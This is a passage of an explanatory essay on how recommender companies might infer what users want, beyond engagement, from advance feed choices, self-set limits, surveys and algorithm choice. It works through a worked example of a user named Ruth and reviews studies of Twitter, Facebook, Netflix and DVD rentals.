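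In practice, companies often ask about single items. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a service that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on only about 0.5 percent of views, because the question interrupts people. Companies then train models to predict the missing answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a weak correlation, around 0.2, with users' actual answers. Questions about single videos also leave out W, since Ruth may be satisfied with the seventh clip and still wish she had gone to bed.

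Asking people how long they had wanted to stay addresses this more directly. If Ruth wanted five items and her logged average is 7.33, the company can work out that the 2.33 extra items equal p/(1 − p), so p is 0.7. But it shouldn't try to reduce unwanted time to zero, because a user who never visits has none, and with the livelier science videos, Ruth's best feed included 1.2 unwanted items per visit.

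Companies could also count how many people visit. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, that suggests the content has become harder to stop consuming. Agarwal and colleagues develop this idea into a method that ignores session length and estimates utility from the timing of return visits. They assume that an impulsive session makes another visit more likely for a short while, and that a useful session does so for longer. They prove that, under this assumption, a company can use records of when people visited and what they saw to tell the two effects apart. They tested the method only on synthetic data, and they leave out long-term addiction, in which someone might return every day for years to something that does her no good.

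Changes to an app's design can also help identify moreish content. A break in the feed gives system 2 a chance to take over, so if many people leave as soon as they reach one, the content is probably moreish. If autoplay increases viewing of gossip much more than viewing of science, gossip is probably more moreish than science.

Breaks can also help the user. Suppose a break replaces one in ten items on the clips feed, and that it has no value in itself and doesn't change Ruth's interest. The model averages the parameters of mixed content, which gives p = 0.63, q = 0.82 and v = 1.35. Ruth now watches about 6.5 clips instead of 7.3, and the utility of a visit rises from 0.17 to 0.24. Real people respond less uniformly. In *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of interruptions to endless scrolling, participants with low self-control and high impulsivity benefited from an explicit pop-up but not from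 gentler, gradual interventions. The study warns against judging such measures by reduced use alone.

Offering more videos to choose from can backfire. Making people pick the next video interrupts system 1, but each thumbnail is another chance to tempt it. If each thumbnail independently has a 0.2 probability of tempting system 1, the probability that at least one of five will is 0.67.

Removing everything tempting wouldn't solve the problem, because a recommendation does no good if the user chooses something else. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, describe how one of them ordered a DVD of the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, returned it unwatched after four months, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. Their system therefore estimates how enriching and how tempting each item is by comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterwards,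 assuming that ratings are more reflective than choices. It did better than systems that ignored temptation, both in simulations and on a standard set of film ratings. They expect it to suit Netflix or YouTube better than social feeds, where people see a post almost as soon as the service recommends it.

All these remedies depend on the company to act. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what users could achieve by changing their own behavior. In this version, system 2 decides whether to start an item, and system 1 decides how long to stay. Suppose clips hold Ruth for ten minutes and science videos, which she values more, for five. She has to refuse more than half of the clips, including some she would have enjoyed, to make science the more engaging thing to show her. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who plan far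 enough ahead. Other users' feeds continue to follow the algorithm's goal instead of theirs. A button that only lets Ruth signal strong disinterest, and takes an extra click, can greatly reduce how far ahead she needs to plan.

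## What a choice made in advance reveals

People can choose a feed before they see any of its posts. When Ruth decides at lunchtime what she will scroll through that evening, her impulsive system 1 has no clip to react to, so her forward-looking system 2 makes the decision alone. Once she starts scrolling, either system may cause her next swipe, and the company can't tell which. Her advance choice could therefore be better evidence of what she wants than the hours of viewing that follow, provided she can predict how she will behave that evening.

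### Two feeds for one evening

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who can visit or avoid a single feed. Their paper does not extend the model to a second feed.

Suppose Ruth must pick feed A or feed B for the evening and stay with it. Feed B has the same numbers as the earlier clips feed (v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0.7). Feed A is identical except that its moreishness, p, is 0.2.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
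|---|---|---|
| p (pull of impulse) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Wanted items | 5 | 5 |
| Unwanted items | 0.25 | 2.33 |
| **Length of visit, T** | **5.25** | **7.33** |
| **Utility of visit, S** | **2.25** | **0.17** |

A company that tested both feeds and kept the one with longer sessions would give her B. If she foresees her impulses, she picks A, which is worth more than 13 times as much to her.

Her choice shows that A is worth more to her, but not how much more or why. She would also pick A if it were just as hard to leave as B and its posts were worth 2 instead of 1.5. Session lengths can narrow down the reasons, by a theorem that Kleinberg and colleagues prove for content in general. If B keeps her longer but is worth less to her, then either B is more moreish, or it holds her interest for longer with posts that are worth less.

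### A user who misjudges her impulses

Now suppose Ruth assumes that she will stop whenever she has had enough, and that B's posts are slightly better than A's, at 1.6 instead of 1.5. She expects a visit to be worth 3.0 on B and 2.5 on A. She picks B and gets about 0.67, when A would have given her 2.25.

This mistake is a problem for a company that wants to check engagement data against people's choices. Ruth chose B in advance and her sessions are longer on B, so the two kinds of evidence agree even though both are wrong.

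Economists distinguish people by how well they predict their own behavior. In a lecture on commitment, Laibson (2018) uses smokers as an example. A sophisticated smoker thinks, "I won't quit smoking next week, though I wish I would." A naive one is sure that he will quit next week, although he has failed for years. Partly naive people fall in between: they know that they have a problem but underestimate it.

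Partial awareness may be enough for choosing a feed, because Ruth only has to rank the feeds correctly. In the example, she picks A as long as she foresees at least a quarter of the unwanted items that each feed will lead her to watch. She would need to foresee 60 percent of them if A were nearly as hard to stop watching as B, with p at 0.6, but the wrong choice would then leave her only 0.33 worse off, compared with 1.58 before. In these examples, she is more likely to choose badly when the choice matters less.

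She can also learn without analyzing herself. After a few evenings on each feed, she may notice that she goes to bed in a better mood after A, even if she doesn't know that p is the reason. A choice between two feeds she has already used is therefore better evidence than her first pick from a list of names.

### Switching in the middle of a session

Many apps put feeds side by side, so a user can switch between them at any time. Suppose Ruth sees the next post from both A and B after every item, and carries on if either post tempts her. The probability that at least one does is 1 − (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.76, which adds 3.17 unwanted items to an average visit. With posts on both feeds worth 1.5 again, the visit is worth 2.5 − 3.17 = −0.67. That is worse than either feed alone, and she wouldn't open the app if she foresaw it.

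The calculation leaves out the benefit of being able to take the better of the two posts while she is still interested. This benefit would have to raise the average value of a post from 1.5 to about 2.1 to make the pair as good for her as A alone. Kleinberg and colleagues study the same trade-off for lists of recommended videos and find that the best list for the user tends to be shorter than the one that maximizes engagement. They also construct an exception, which arises because a longer list can make a wary user choosier about whether to stay at all.

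Ruth's swipes between feeds are poor evidence of what she wants. When exactly one of the two posts tempts her, it is B's about nine times in ten. A company that counted each swipe as a choice of algorithm would therefore conclude that she prefers B, but it would be measuring moreishness again.

A change of feed on Sunday afternoon and a swipe at eleven at night can leave similar entries in a log, but the swipe is more like a click. Choices made outside a session are not always calm. Someone who deletes a feed at one in the morning, disgusted at having lost two hours to it, may be acting on a mood that will be gone by breakfast.

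### Why anyone would want a smaller menu

So far Ruth has chosen between feeds. She might also choose which feeds to have available later, and economists have a theory of such choices. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) imagine a woman deciding in the morning where to have lunch. She isn't hungry yet and would rather eat a vegetarian dish than a hamburger, but she knows that by lunchtime she will crave the hamburger. So she goes to a vegetarian restaurant, even if another restaurant serves both the same dish and hamburgers.

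In standard economic theory, a decision-maker judges a menu by the best item on it, so an extra item can never make the menu worse, and she has no reason to prefer a shorter one. Someone who prefers a menu without a hamburger to the same menu with one must expect the hamburger to harm her in some way. Perhaps she expects to give in and eat it, or to resist and find resisting unpleasant.

Gul and Pesendorfer show that four assumptions about a person's preferences over menus are equivalent to a simple formula. Let u be the worth of an option when it is the only one available, and let c be the craving for it (they write v). Then:

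Value of a menu = (highest u + c on the menu) − (highest c on the menu)

She picks the option with the highest u + c, a compromise between what she thinks best and what she craves. If she craves a different option most, the difference in craving between the two is the utility she loses by resisting it.

Suppose science is worth 4 to Ruth and clips are worth 1, and she never craves science. The table gives the value of each menu when her craving for clips is moderate (c = 2) and when it is strong (c = 5).

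| What is available | Moderate craving | Strong craving |
|---|---|---|
| Science only | 4 | 4 |
| Clips only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 (she watches science) | 1 (she watches clips) |

Ruth prefers to be offered only science in both cases. With a moderate craving, she watches science whether or not the clips are there, but their presence halves the value of her evening. The company would see that she never watches them and might reasonably conclude that they do no harm. It could learn of the harm only from her wish to have them removed.

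Hiding the clips feed is better evidence of temptation than switching to science, because someone who switches may just like science more.

People who don't remove the clips may still be tempted by them. A naive user leaves them in because she expects to ignore them. Another user may leave them in because she is unsure what mood she will be in. The economist David Kreps had earlier developed a theory of such people, who prefer larger menus because they value flexibility, and Gul and Pesendorfer built on his approach. Ruth, for example, might keep the clips for Saturday afternoons and put up with them on weeknights.

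Whether a company should side with the earlier choice is a separate question. In Robert Strotz's older theory, the diner's preferences change between morning and lunchtime, and her morning self tries to outwit the later one. Taking away the hamburger helps one self and hurts the other, so it isn't a clear gain. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, her preferences stay the same all day and the hamburger is only a temptation, so she is clearly better off without it. When temptation is too strong to resist, the two theories predict the same behavior, so records of what Ruth picked in the afternoon and watched at night can't establish whether her earlier choice protected her from temptation or overrode a later preference.

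### How far a feed resembles a menu

A diner reads the whole menu before ordering, but nobody knows in advance which posts a feed will contain. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory can account for some of this uncertainty, because the options on their menus may be lotteries. A science feed could count as one lottery over possible evenings and a clips feed as another.

A bigger difference is that choosing a feed rarely binds anyone. A diner who has sat down at the vegetarian restaurant can't order a hamburger at that lunch, but Ruth can usually switch back to her old feed with one tap as soon as she opens the app. Deleting the old feed, or at least making it inconvenient to reach, would be closer to what the diner does.

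The theory also assumes that only the most tempting item matters. One of its four assumptions, which Gul and Pesendorfer call set betweenness, implies that combining two menus never produces one worse than both. Ruth's two tabs break this rule, since a visit is worth 2.25 with A alone, 0.17 with B alone and −0.67 with both. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that this could happen if temptations add up, or if what tempts a person varies at random, but exclude such cases to stay close to standard theory. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, object that set betweenness rules out plausible kinds of temptation, and propose replacing it with other assumptions. Feeds seem to support their objection, since a person who resists one clip soon sees another.

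Resistance may also depend on what else is available. Noor and Takeoka (2015), in *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, modify the theory so that self-control weakens when temptation is present. Ruth might then easily skip celebrity gossip among science posts but fail to skip it next to shouting clips. If so, her response to gossip on one feed doesn't reliably predict her response to it on another.

### Films for tonight and films for next week

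Theories of temptation predict that people will choose differently for later than for now. Films are a convenient test because most people can name some they feel they ought to see and others they would rather watch after work.

In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people choose from 24 films, some highbrow, such as *Schindler's List*, and some lowbrow, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. Of the films people picked for the same evening, 66 percent were lowbrow, compared with 37 percent for the following Wednesday and 29 percent for the Wednesday after that. In a second experiment, people chose between instant-win lottery tickets, the tempting option, and tickets for a later prize draw, the patient one. As the researchers had predicted, people chose the later draw more often when they chose for several occasions at once than when they chose one at a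 time.

Impatience may not be the whole explanation. People also like variety when they choose several things together, and the researchers predicted and found that such choices were more mixed. Someone who has already put two comedies on her list may add *Schindler's List* for contrast. A person who sets up a feed also chooses many posts at once, and may ask for 20 percent foreign news because a feed of only football looks one-sided on the settings page. The researchers end by asking which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want, but they leave the question open.

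Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. Their data came from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers paid a flat monthly fee to keep three films at a time for as long as they liked. They ranked the films they wanted, and whenever they returned one, the company sent the next on the list. Customers therefore chose each film days or weeks before deciding whether to watch it. The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006.

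To place films on a scale, the researchers asked 145 Americans to rate a sample of them in two ways. One rating was for how much a person *should* watch the film because of its long-term benefits, and the other was for how much a person would *want* to watch it because it is enjoyable at the time. Each film's score was the difference between the two ratings. A statistical model used genre, age and other features to extend these scores from 500 films to the 17,258 in the company's catalog. *Kokoda Frontline*, an Australian war documentary from 1942, had the highest score, and *Alien vs. Predator* had one of the lowest.

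Customers did keep the worthier films longer, by about 2 percent for each standard deviation in the score. The model predicts that the same customer would keep the war documentary about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Customers also returned 13.3 percent of pairs out of order when the worthier film had been higher on their list, compared with 11.3 percent when it had been lower.

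The two-percentage-point gap is probably an underestimate, because it includes pairs in which the first film was already on its way back when the second arrived. Even so, most returns followed the order of the list, and most of the reversals would presumably have happened anyway. Choices made in advance and on the night usually agreed. If feeds are similar, a user's choice of algorithm will usually reveal only what a company could have guessed from her viewing.

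Customers may keep documentaries longer because they are waiting for the rare evening when they are in the mood for one, rather than because they are procrastinating. Milkman and colleagues tested this by looking at customers' rental experience, since people have no reason to unlearn a sensible habit. For customers who had rented one standard deviation more films than average, the link between a film's score and how long they kept it was nearly 40 percent weaker. They still rented worthy films, if anything slightly more of them, so they seem to have become better at doing what they had planned.

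The researchers also surveyed 121 people who had at some point rented a worthy film before another film but returned it after. About 65 percent said the other film had appealed to them more when it was time to watch one. Another 31 percent said they had been saving the worthy film for the right mood, and 4 percent said they had liked it so much that they kept it.

None of this shows that customers chose better when they made the list than when they picked a film in the evening. The ratings came from strangers, so a film's score doesn't show whether a particular customer thought she should watch it. Plans can also be too virtuous. Keinan and Kivetz, in *Repenting Hyperopia*, found that people's regret at having chosen virtue over pleasure, such as work over fun, grows as time passes. A user who replaces every joke in her feed with economics may be glad the next day and regret it in ten years.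 Her advance choice would then be sincere and calm, but still not what she wants on reflection.

### Limits that people set for themselves

The film studies compare what people choose at different times, but they don't show that anyone wants the earlier choice to override the later one. Better evidence would be people limiting their own later options, as the diner does when she avoids the hamburger.

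Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, gave some participants in an experiment a commitment device, a way to restrict their own later options. According to the Hamilton Project's summary of the work, *Digital addiction* (2026), the experiment had 1,933 participants and ran in three-week periods. Some of them received a phone function that let them set a daily time limit for each app, though nobody paid them to use it. They usually couldn't override a limit on the spot.

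These are the binding limits that 78 percent of participants kept to the end, according to the figure Brown cites. Over 12 weeks, the function reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, which implies around 2 hours 20 minutes a day without it. The persistence is more telling than the initial uptake, because someone who sets a limit out of curiosity, or to cooperate with the study, can loosen it once it becomes a nuisance.

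The experiment also suggests that Ruth's mistake about feed B is common. Allcott and colleagues found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid too little attention to how habits form. Participants who were paid $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use were still using it less after the three weeks of payments ended. So people who choose a feed for the coming month may overlook how a month of watching it will change their habits. *Digital addiction*, a 2026 policy brief by the same economists, attributes about a third of social media use to addiction. The brief draws on the original experiment, which took place in 2020, when the pandemic was keeping many people at home.

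A time limit reveals less about content than a choice of feed does. It is also less effective, because it cuts Ruth off even on evenings when she has good reason to keep watching. In the two-feed example, with v back at 1.5, her best limit on feed B is four items a visit. This would raise the value of a visit from 0.17 to 0.89, still far below the 2.25 that feed A offers with no limit.

A company can still learn something about its feed from the limits people set. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company optimizing for engagement track how many people voluntarily add break reminders. If the number rises, the extra engagement is probably leaving users worse off. This works even if the company can't interpret any single person's decision, and the company could equally track how many people leave the default feed for a calmer one.

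### When people sign up for anything

Gym memberships show why it is risky to read too much into a commitment. Milkman and colleagues cite a study by Ulrike Malmendier and Stefano DellaVigna of members who paid a flat fee when paying per visit would have been cheaper. A member who overestimated how often she would go, like the naive version of Ruth, might choose the same contract as one who knew exactly how lazy she was and wanted each visit to feel free.

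A contract with a penalty looks easier to interpret. Suppose a gym offers members a contract that charges them for missing an attendance target and pays nothing for meeting it. In theory, only someone who expects to lack willpower should accept.

But suppose the gym also offers a contract that charges members for going too *often*, and half of those who accepted the first contract accept this one too. It is hard to think of a self-control problem that would make both attractive to the same person. Some of these members may have misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, and others may have felt obliged to accept whatever the gym proposed. A member who knows her own weakness well, on the other hand, might refuse the first contract because she expects to miss the target and pay the penalty.

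The most useful thing menu theory offers a company is the inference from commitment to temptation, but that inference is weaker if people accept commitments carelessly. A user who accepts a "calmer feed" when a button appears may be like the imagined gym members who agree to everything. The phone limits are less open to this objection because people lived with them for weeks. Unlike gym members under contract, users can leave a feed without penalty, so fear of a penalty can't explain why they refuse one, but they also have less reason to think before accepting.

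To check whether users would accept any change they are offered, a service could offer a sample of them a feed with less shouting and, some weeks later, one with more, reversing the order for half of them. Users who accept one and refuse the other are probably expressing a preference. If half of those who accept the calmer feed also accept the louder one, the service should put little weight on a single acceptance and wait to see which feed people still have a month later.

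## Where users' stated preferences and their engagement part ways

A company can also ask people about the posts it shows them, to find wants that their engagement doesn't reveal. Asking adds little if people say they want the same posts that hold their attention. Researchers have compared people's answers with their behavior on Twitter, on Facebook and with an imitation feed. The two often match, but they differ over politics in particular.

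### Twenty posts on Twitter

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined Twitter's ranking in February 2023, a few months before the service became X. The researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension copied the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for each person, and covered the page so that nobody could read them early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. This chronological list depends on whom people follow, not on what the algorithm predicts they will click on.

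Participants then saw the posts from both lists in random order. For each one, they answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" to whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. They also rated the emotions the writer expressed and the emotions they felt themselves. If they considered a post political, they said whether it was hostile to the opposing side. Some people took part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of lists.

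The table shows how the engagement-based list differed from the chronological one in standard deviations, which measure how much scores typically vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger the writer expresses | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader feels | +0.27 | +0.37 |
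| Hostility toward the opposing political side | +0.24 | |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 | |
| Reader's view of their own side after reading | +0.08 | |

Overall, people rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher, but their behavior favors it much more clearly. According to an analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. Ratings and posts seen are in different units, but it would have been hard to predict such a large gap in use from the ratings alone.

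Users rated the algorithm's posts higher overall, but they wanted the political posts it picked for predicted engagement less than the political posts in the chronological list. The algorithm presumably did better than the chronological list on other subjects, so this result is a reason to distrust engagement as a guide to which political posts users want, but not as a guide on every subject.

The increase in hostility could partly reflect a larger number of political posts, because posts that a reader didn't consider political counted as having no hostility. But anger also rose when Milli and colleagues looked at political posts alone. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study captured only the top of each feed at a few moments.

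The answers are also only somewhat reflective. Milli and colleagues put the length of the survey at about 30 minutes, and each post required at least ten judgments. That leaves around ten seconds per judgment, including the time to read the post, though people still had more time to think than they would while scrolling.

### A feed made from people's answers

Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed based on the ratings. They gave each post 1 point for a "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for a "no", then kept each person's ten highest-scoring posts and broke ties at random. Compared with Twitter's selection, the posts in the new feed expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and political hostility.

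Hostility fell almost entirely because the simulated feed had fewer posts from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before. The researchers also found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either side afterwards.

This result complicates the expectation that people will ask for fairer content once they stop to think. Some participants may have thought about it and decided that their opponents deserved the insults. Others may have said "yes" to a post just because they enjoyed it. In Ashton and Franklin's terms, a Democrat's enjoyment of a joke about Republicans could be a righteous pleasure or a guilty one, and his answer to the question about tweets "like" this one doesn't show which. If it is a guilty pleasure, a feed built from his ratings caters to it just as a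 feed built from his clicks would.

The simulation also had few posts to choose from. On average, 2.35 posts appeared in both lists, so each person rated about 18 different posts, and the simulated feed kept ten of them. Twitter had already selected many of those 18 for engagement. A reader who would have welcomed a courteous argument from the other side couldn't get one unless it was already among them.

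A real service starts with hundreds of candidate posts. From that many, a feed based on ratings might select posts by courteous opponents, or it might have enough agreeable posts to exclude opponents altogether. The audit can't show which is more likely.

### Friends of another race on Facebook

An earlier study of Facebook seems to contradict the Twitter result. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue that people are more prejudiced when they act quickly than when they deliberate, so an algorithm that learns from quick reactions will pick up prejudices its users don't endorse.

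In the main test, 662 American Facebook users shared their screens on a video call. They went through the first 60 posts in their feeds and rated each one that came from a person, using a seven-point scale from "can skip" to "definitely want to see". The interviewers recorded each poster's apparent race. Among posts that a user rated equally, Facebook placed those from people of the user's own race 1.19 positions higher on average than the others. A smaller study in India, which compared Hindus and Muslims, found a similar difference of 1.11 positions.

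For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race wrote 59.9 percent of those posts, 50.5 percent of the first ten posts in the feed, and 44.7 percent of the ten posts the user most wanted to see. These figures imply that ranking by stated preference would have shown users fewer posts by people of their own race, though Agan and colleagues didn't build such a feed.

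The evidence that haste is responsible is less consistent. In a laboratory experiment, 981 people chose films that strangers had supposedly recommended. Participants favored recommendations from people of their own race and gender by 3.1 percentage points when rushed and by 1.4 points when they had plenty of time. In a second experiment, 753 white men showed no significant favoritism in either condition. But algorithms trained on the rushed choices favored the participants' own group more in both experiments.

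Facebook's friend suggestions showed no detectable racial bias, and users reported thinking harder about whom to befriend than about which posts to interact with. But the comparison is loose because the researchers asked how familiar each suggested person was, not how much the user wanted them as a friend.

Asking people what they wanted to see reduced favoritism toward their own group on Facebook but seemed to increase it on Twitter. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favoritism may be partly deliberate, while favoritism by race or religion is more automatic. On reflection, a white user has no obvious reason to want a Black friend's holiday photos ranked lower, but a Democrat may have several reasons to want a Republican's post about taxes ranked lower. On this account, asking people removes only the biases they wouldn't defend.

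The posts also differed. Many of the people posting on Facebook were friends the user had already accepted, and most of what friends post has nothing to do with race. Political posts, by contrast, are usually about what divides the two sides.

People may also be more willing to admit that they dislike the other party than that they prefer their own race. Agan and colleagues didn't tell participants the purpose of their study, and none of the 50 they asked guessed that it concerned race. They add that participants would have had to keep a running tally over 60 posts to hide a bias. This makes deliberate concealment unlikely, but it is less convincing against the possibility that people were slightly more generous to friends of another race because an interviewer was watching.

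### Arguments people join but don't value

Agan and colleagues propose that companies find out which actions users think about most and use them to correct for impulse. For example, they suggest that commenting on a TikTok video is less automatic than letting it play. Newer evidence from X, however, suggests that the effort an action takes is an unreliable guide to users' preferences.

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users with the values expressed by posts in their feeds. A language model labeled the posts using a standard list of 19 values, such as tradition and caring. The researchers calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when a person's ordering of the values matches the ordering in the posts and −1 when it is reversed.

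People followed accounts that fitted their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the posts that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts correlated negatively with their values, at −0.15.

| Fit with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
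| Posts the user replies to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Writing a reply takes more effort than tapping "like", yet replies fit people's values least, probably because people reply to things they disagree with. Epstein and colleagues point out that Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with posts she detests could therefore be shown more of them, and argue again. Companies have a commercial reason to keep rewarding replies. Cunningham and colleagues gathered the experience of platform staff, who generally found that engagement involving more effort, such as a longer comment, did more for long-term retention.

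Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this feedback loop directly, and their data include few replies. They recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, of which 6.8 percent, or about 65, were replies. A mismatch in values can also be welcome. Someone who cares about refugees may want to see posts that attack refugees so that she can reply.

Still, the results show that "engagement" is too broad a category to compare with stated preferences. A company that replaced replies with reposts in its ranking formula might match its users' values more closely, even without asking users about them.

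### One minute of scrolling and ten coins

People who rate posts one at a time can say "yes" to all of them. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, made young American adults choose between kinds of news. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and interact with them as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

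The researchers classed half of the posts as high quality, such as fact-checks or stories from news outlets with good reliability ratings. The rest came from unreliable, conspiratorial or highly partisan sources. Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts but did not engage with them significantly more. Kim and colleagues show the size of this difference only in a chart.

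A person counted as having a gap if he interacted with a low-quality post but gave that category one coin or none. This is a lenient test. Ten coins divided equally among eight posts would come to 1.25 each, so one coin is nearly an equal share. Someone who spread his coins almost evenly and tapped "like" on one conspiracy post could qualify. Perhaps unsurprisingly, 34 of the 38 people who passed the other checks qualified.

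Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who showed no gap between their stated preferences and their engagement, because they wanted to know how people explain such a gap. Their 20 interviews can't show how common these gaps are. The people they interviewed were, unsurprisingly, critical of engagement-based feeds, although a few were happy with their own.

Many blamed the platforms. They thought controversy attracts engagement, that companies earn money from it, and that the most opinionated users have too much influence because they interact the most. One described liking a single conspiracy post and then receiving a flood of them. These explanations are plausible, but they don't account for what happened in the first minute of the study, when everyone saw a fixed set of posts and no algorithm was learning from their behavior.

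In the interviews, participants arranged a feed from 15 posts for an imaginary person, such as a 24-year-old activist or a young conservative. They put trustworthy sources near the top. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did, by 0.67 standard deviations.

The feeds also contained about as much political variety as the engagement ranking, whereas the Twitter simulation had removed political opponents. The task may explain the difference. The Twitter users said what they wanted to see, while Kim and colleagues asked people to name the values that should guide somebody else's feed and then apply them. It is easier to recommend both Fox News and CNN to an invented 18-year-old than to choose both for oneself.

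Four of the 20 produced something close to an engagement-based feed. Two did so on purpose because they were thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but couldn't turn that preference into a ranking because they didn't know which sources were reliable. This is an example of the articulation gap.

### What Netflix learned from stars

The usual argument against stated preferences is that people describe who they would like to be. The standard example comes from Netflix in 2017, when it was about to replace five-star ratings with thumbs up and thumbs down. Its head of product, Todd Yellin, said there was a large disconnect between what people rated highly and what they watched. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) quotes his example of a viewer who would give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and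 three to the latest Adam Sandler film.

Netflix's official explanation, given in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, was instead that star ratings confused members. On shopping and review sites, a star rating contributes to a public average, so many members didn't realize that on Netflix it affected their own recommendations. Someone who thinks she is reviewing a documentary for others may give it five stars for its importance. With thumbs, people understood that they were teaching the system about their tastes, and in tests they gave three times as many ratings.

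Netflix had also come to need ratings less. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, both Netflix employees at the time, explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) that in the DVD era a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched a film. Streaming let the company record what people watched, when, on which device, and which recommendations they ignored. Netflix concluded that it had much better ways to help people find something to watch than predicting their star ratings.

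Netflix judged whether a change to its algorithms was "better" mainly by whether members kept subscribing and how much they watched. Recommendations based on viewing data will naturally do well on the second measure. The experience shows that ratings are a poor predictor of what someone will watch after work. It doesn't show that the viewer was wrong about the documentary, or that she would regret watching it. Netflix also still asks members for their opinions, and a thumbs-down removes a title from the member's homepage, however much of it she watched.

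### What platforms learned from surveys

Social media companies have also mostly kept surveying their users. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about single posts, and Meta still asks users about Facebook's short videos. The results are often useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by whether it predicted that users would call a post "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. Several platforms had at least one survey-based prediction that correlated with long-term retention, although Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

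Users' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Platform staff reported that asking users whether a post made them angry gave different results from asking whether it would make *people* angry. Most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube tried a scale that ran from "not good" through three grades of "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

The academic studies differ in the same way. The Twitter question mentioned no limit, Agan and colleagues reminded people that Facebook has more posts than it can show, and the coins imposed a limit. Someone might say she wants tweets like a certain joke, rate it 3 out of 7 when reminded of what else is available, and give it no coins, without changing her mind about the joke.

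Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can experiment until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the company was selecting a stated preference that supported its policy rather than discovering what users wanted, though the question may still have been a sensible way to find misinformation.

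A small group of very active users can't dominate a survey of a random sample the way they can dominate click counts. But survey answers are scarce, so companies have to predict most of them. One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 between its predictions and people's real answers, which means the predictions account for only about 4 percent of the variation in those answers. Accuracy also varies by subject, so a model that predicts answers about cats well may fail on politics, where the Twitter audit found that people's answers matter most.

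### Rating posts and choosing a rule

Choosing an algorithm avoids some of these problems because users don't have to answer a survey about every post. It also lets them express preferences that ratings leave out.

Suppose Ruth rates 18 posts and says "yes" to 12, nine of which are about the same election. If a service keeps ten of the 12 at random, an average of 7.5 will be about the election. She may have meant every "yes" and still want only two election posts a day. One of the young adults in the interviews placed posts from Fox News and CNN next to each other so that the reader wouldn't get too much of one kind of content, a preference that rating each post separately could not have conveyed.

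Ruth's ratings also don't let her tell the service how to use them. Even if she rejects every shouting clip it shows her, she can't use a rating to say that her viewing time should count for less.

Milli and colleagues inadvertently showed how much the choice of ranking algorithm matters. Participants rated posts on a scale with only three answers, so many posts tied. When the researchers broke ties in favor of posts without political hostility instead of at random, the simulated feed contained far less hostility and no longer showed people more posts from their own side. Participants' ratings were the same in both versions. If participants had been asked to choose between the two versions, they would have been choosing a ranking algorithm, and some who said "yes" to the insults might well have picked the less hostile one.

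## What people do when they can pick the algorithm

No one was able to choose between the two feeds that researchers built from the same Twitter ratings. Years earlier, in November 2014, MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films, had launched a new version that let users switch between four ranking algorithms whenever they liked. *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, 2015) tracked what 3,005 existing users did over the next five months.

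### Peasant, Warrior, Wizard and Bard

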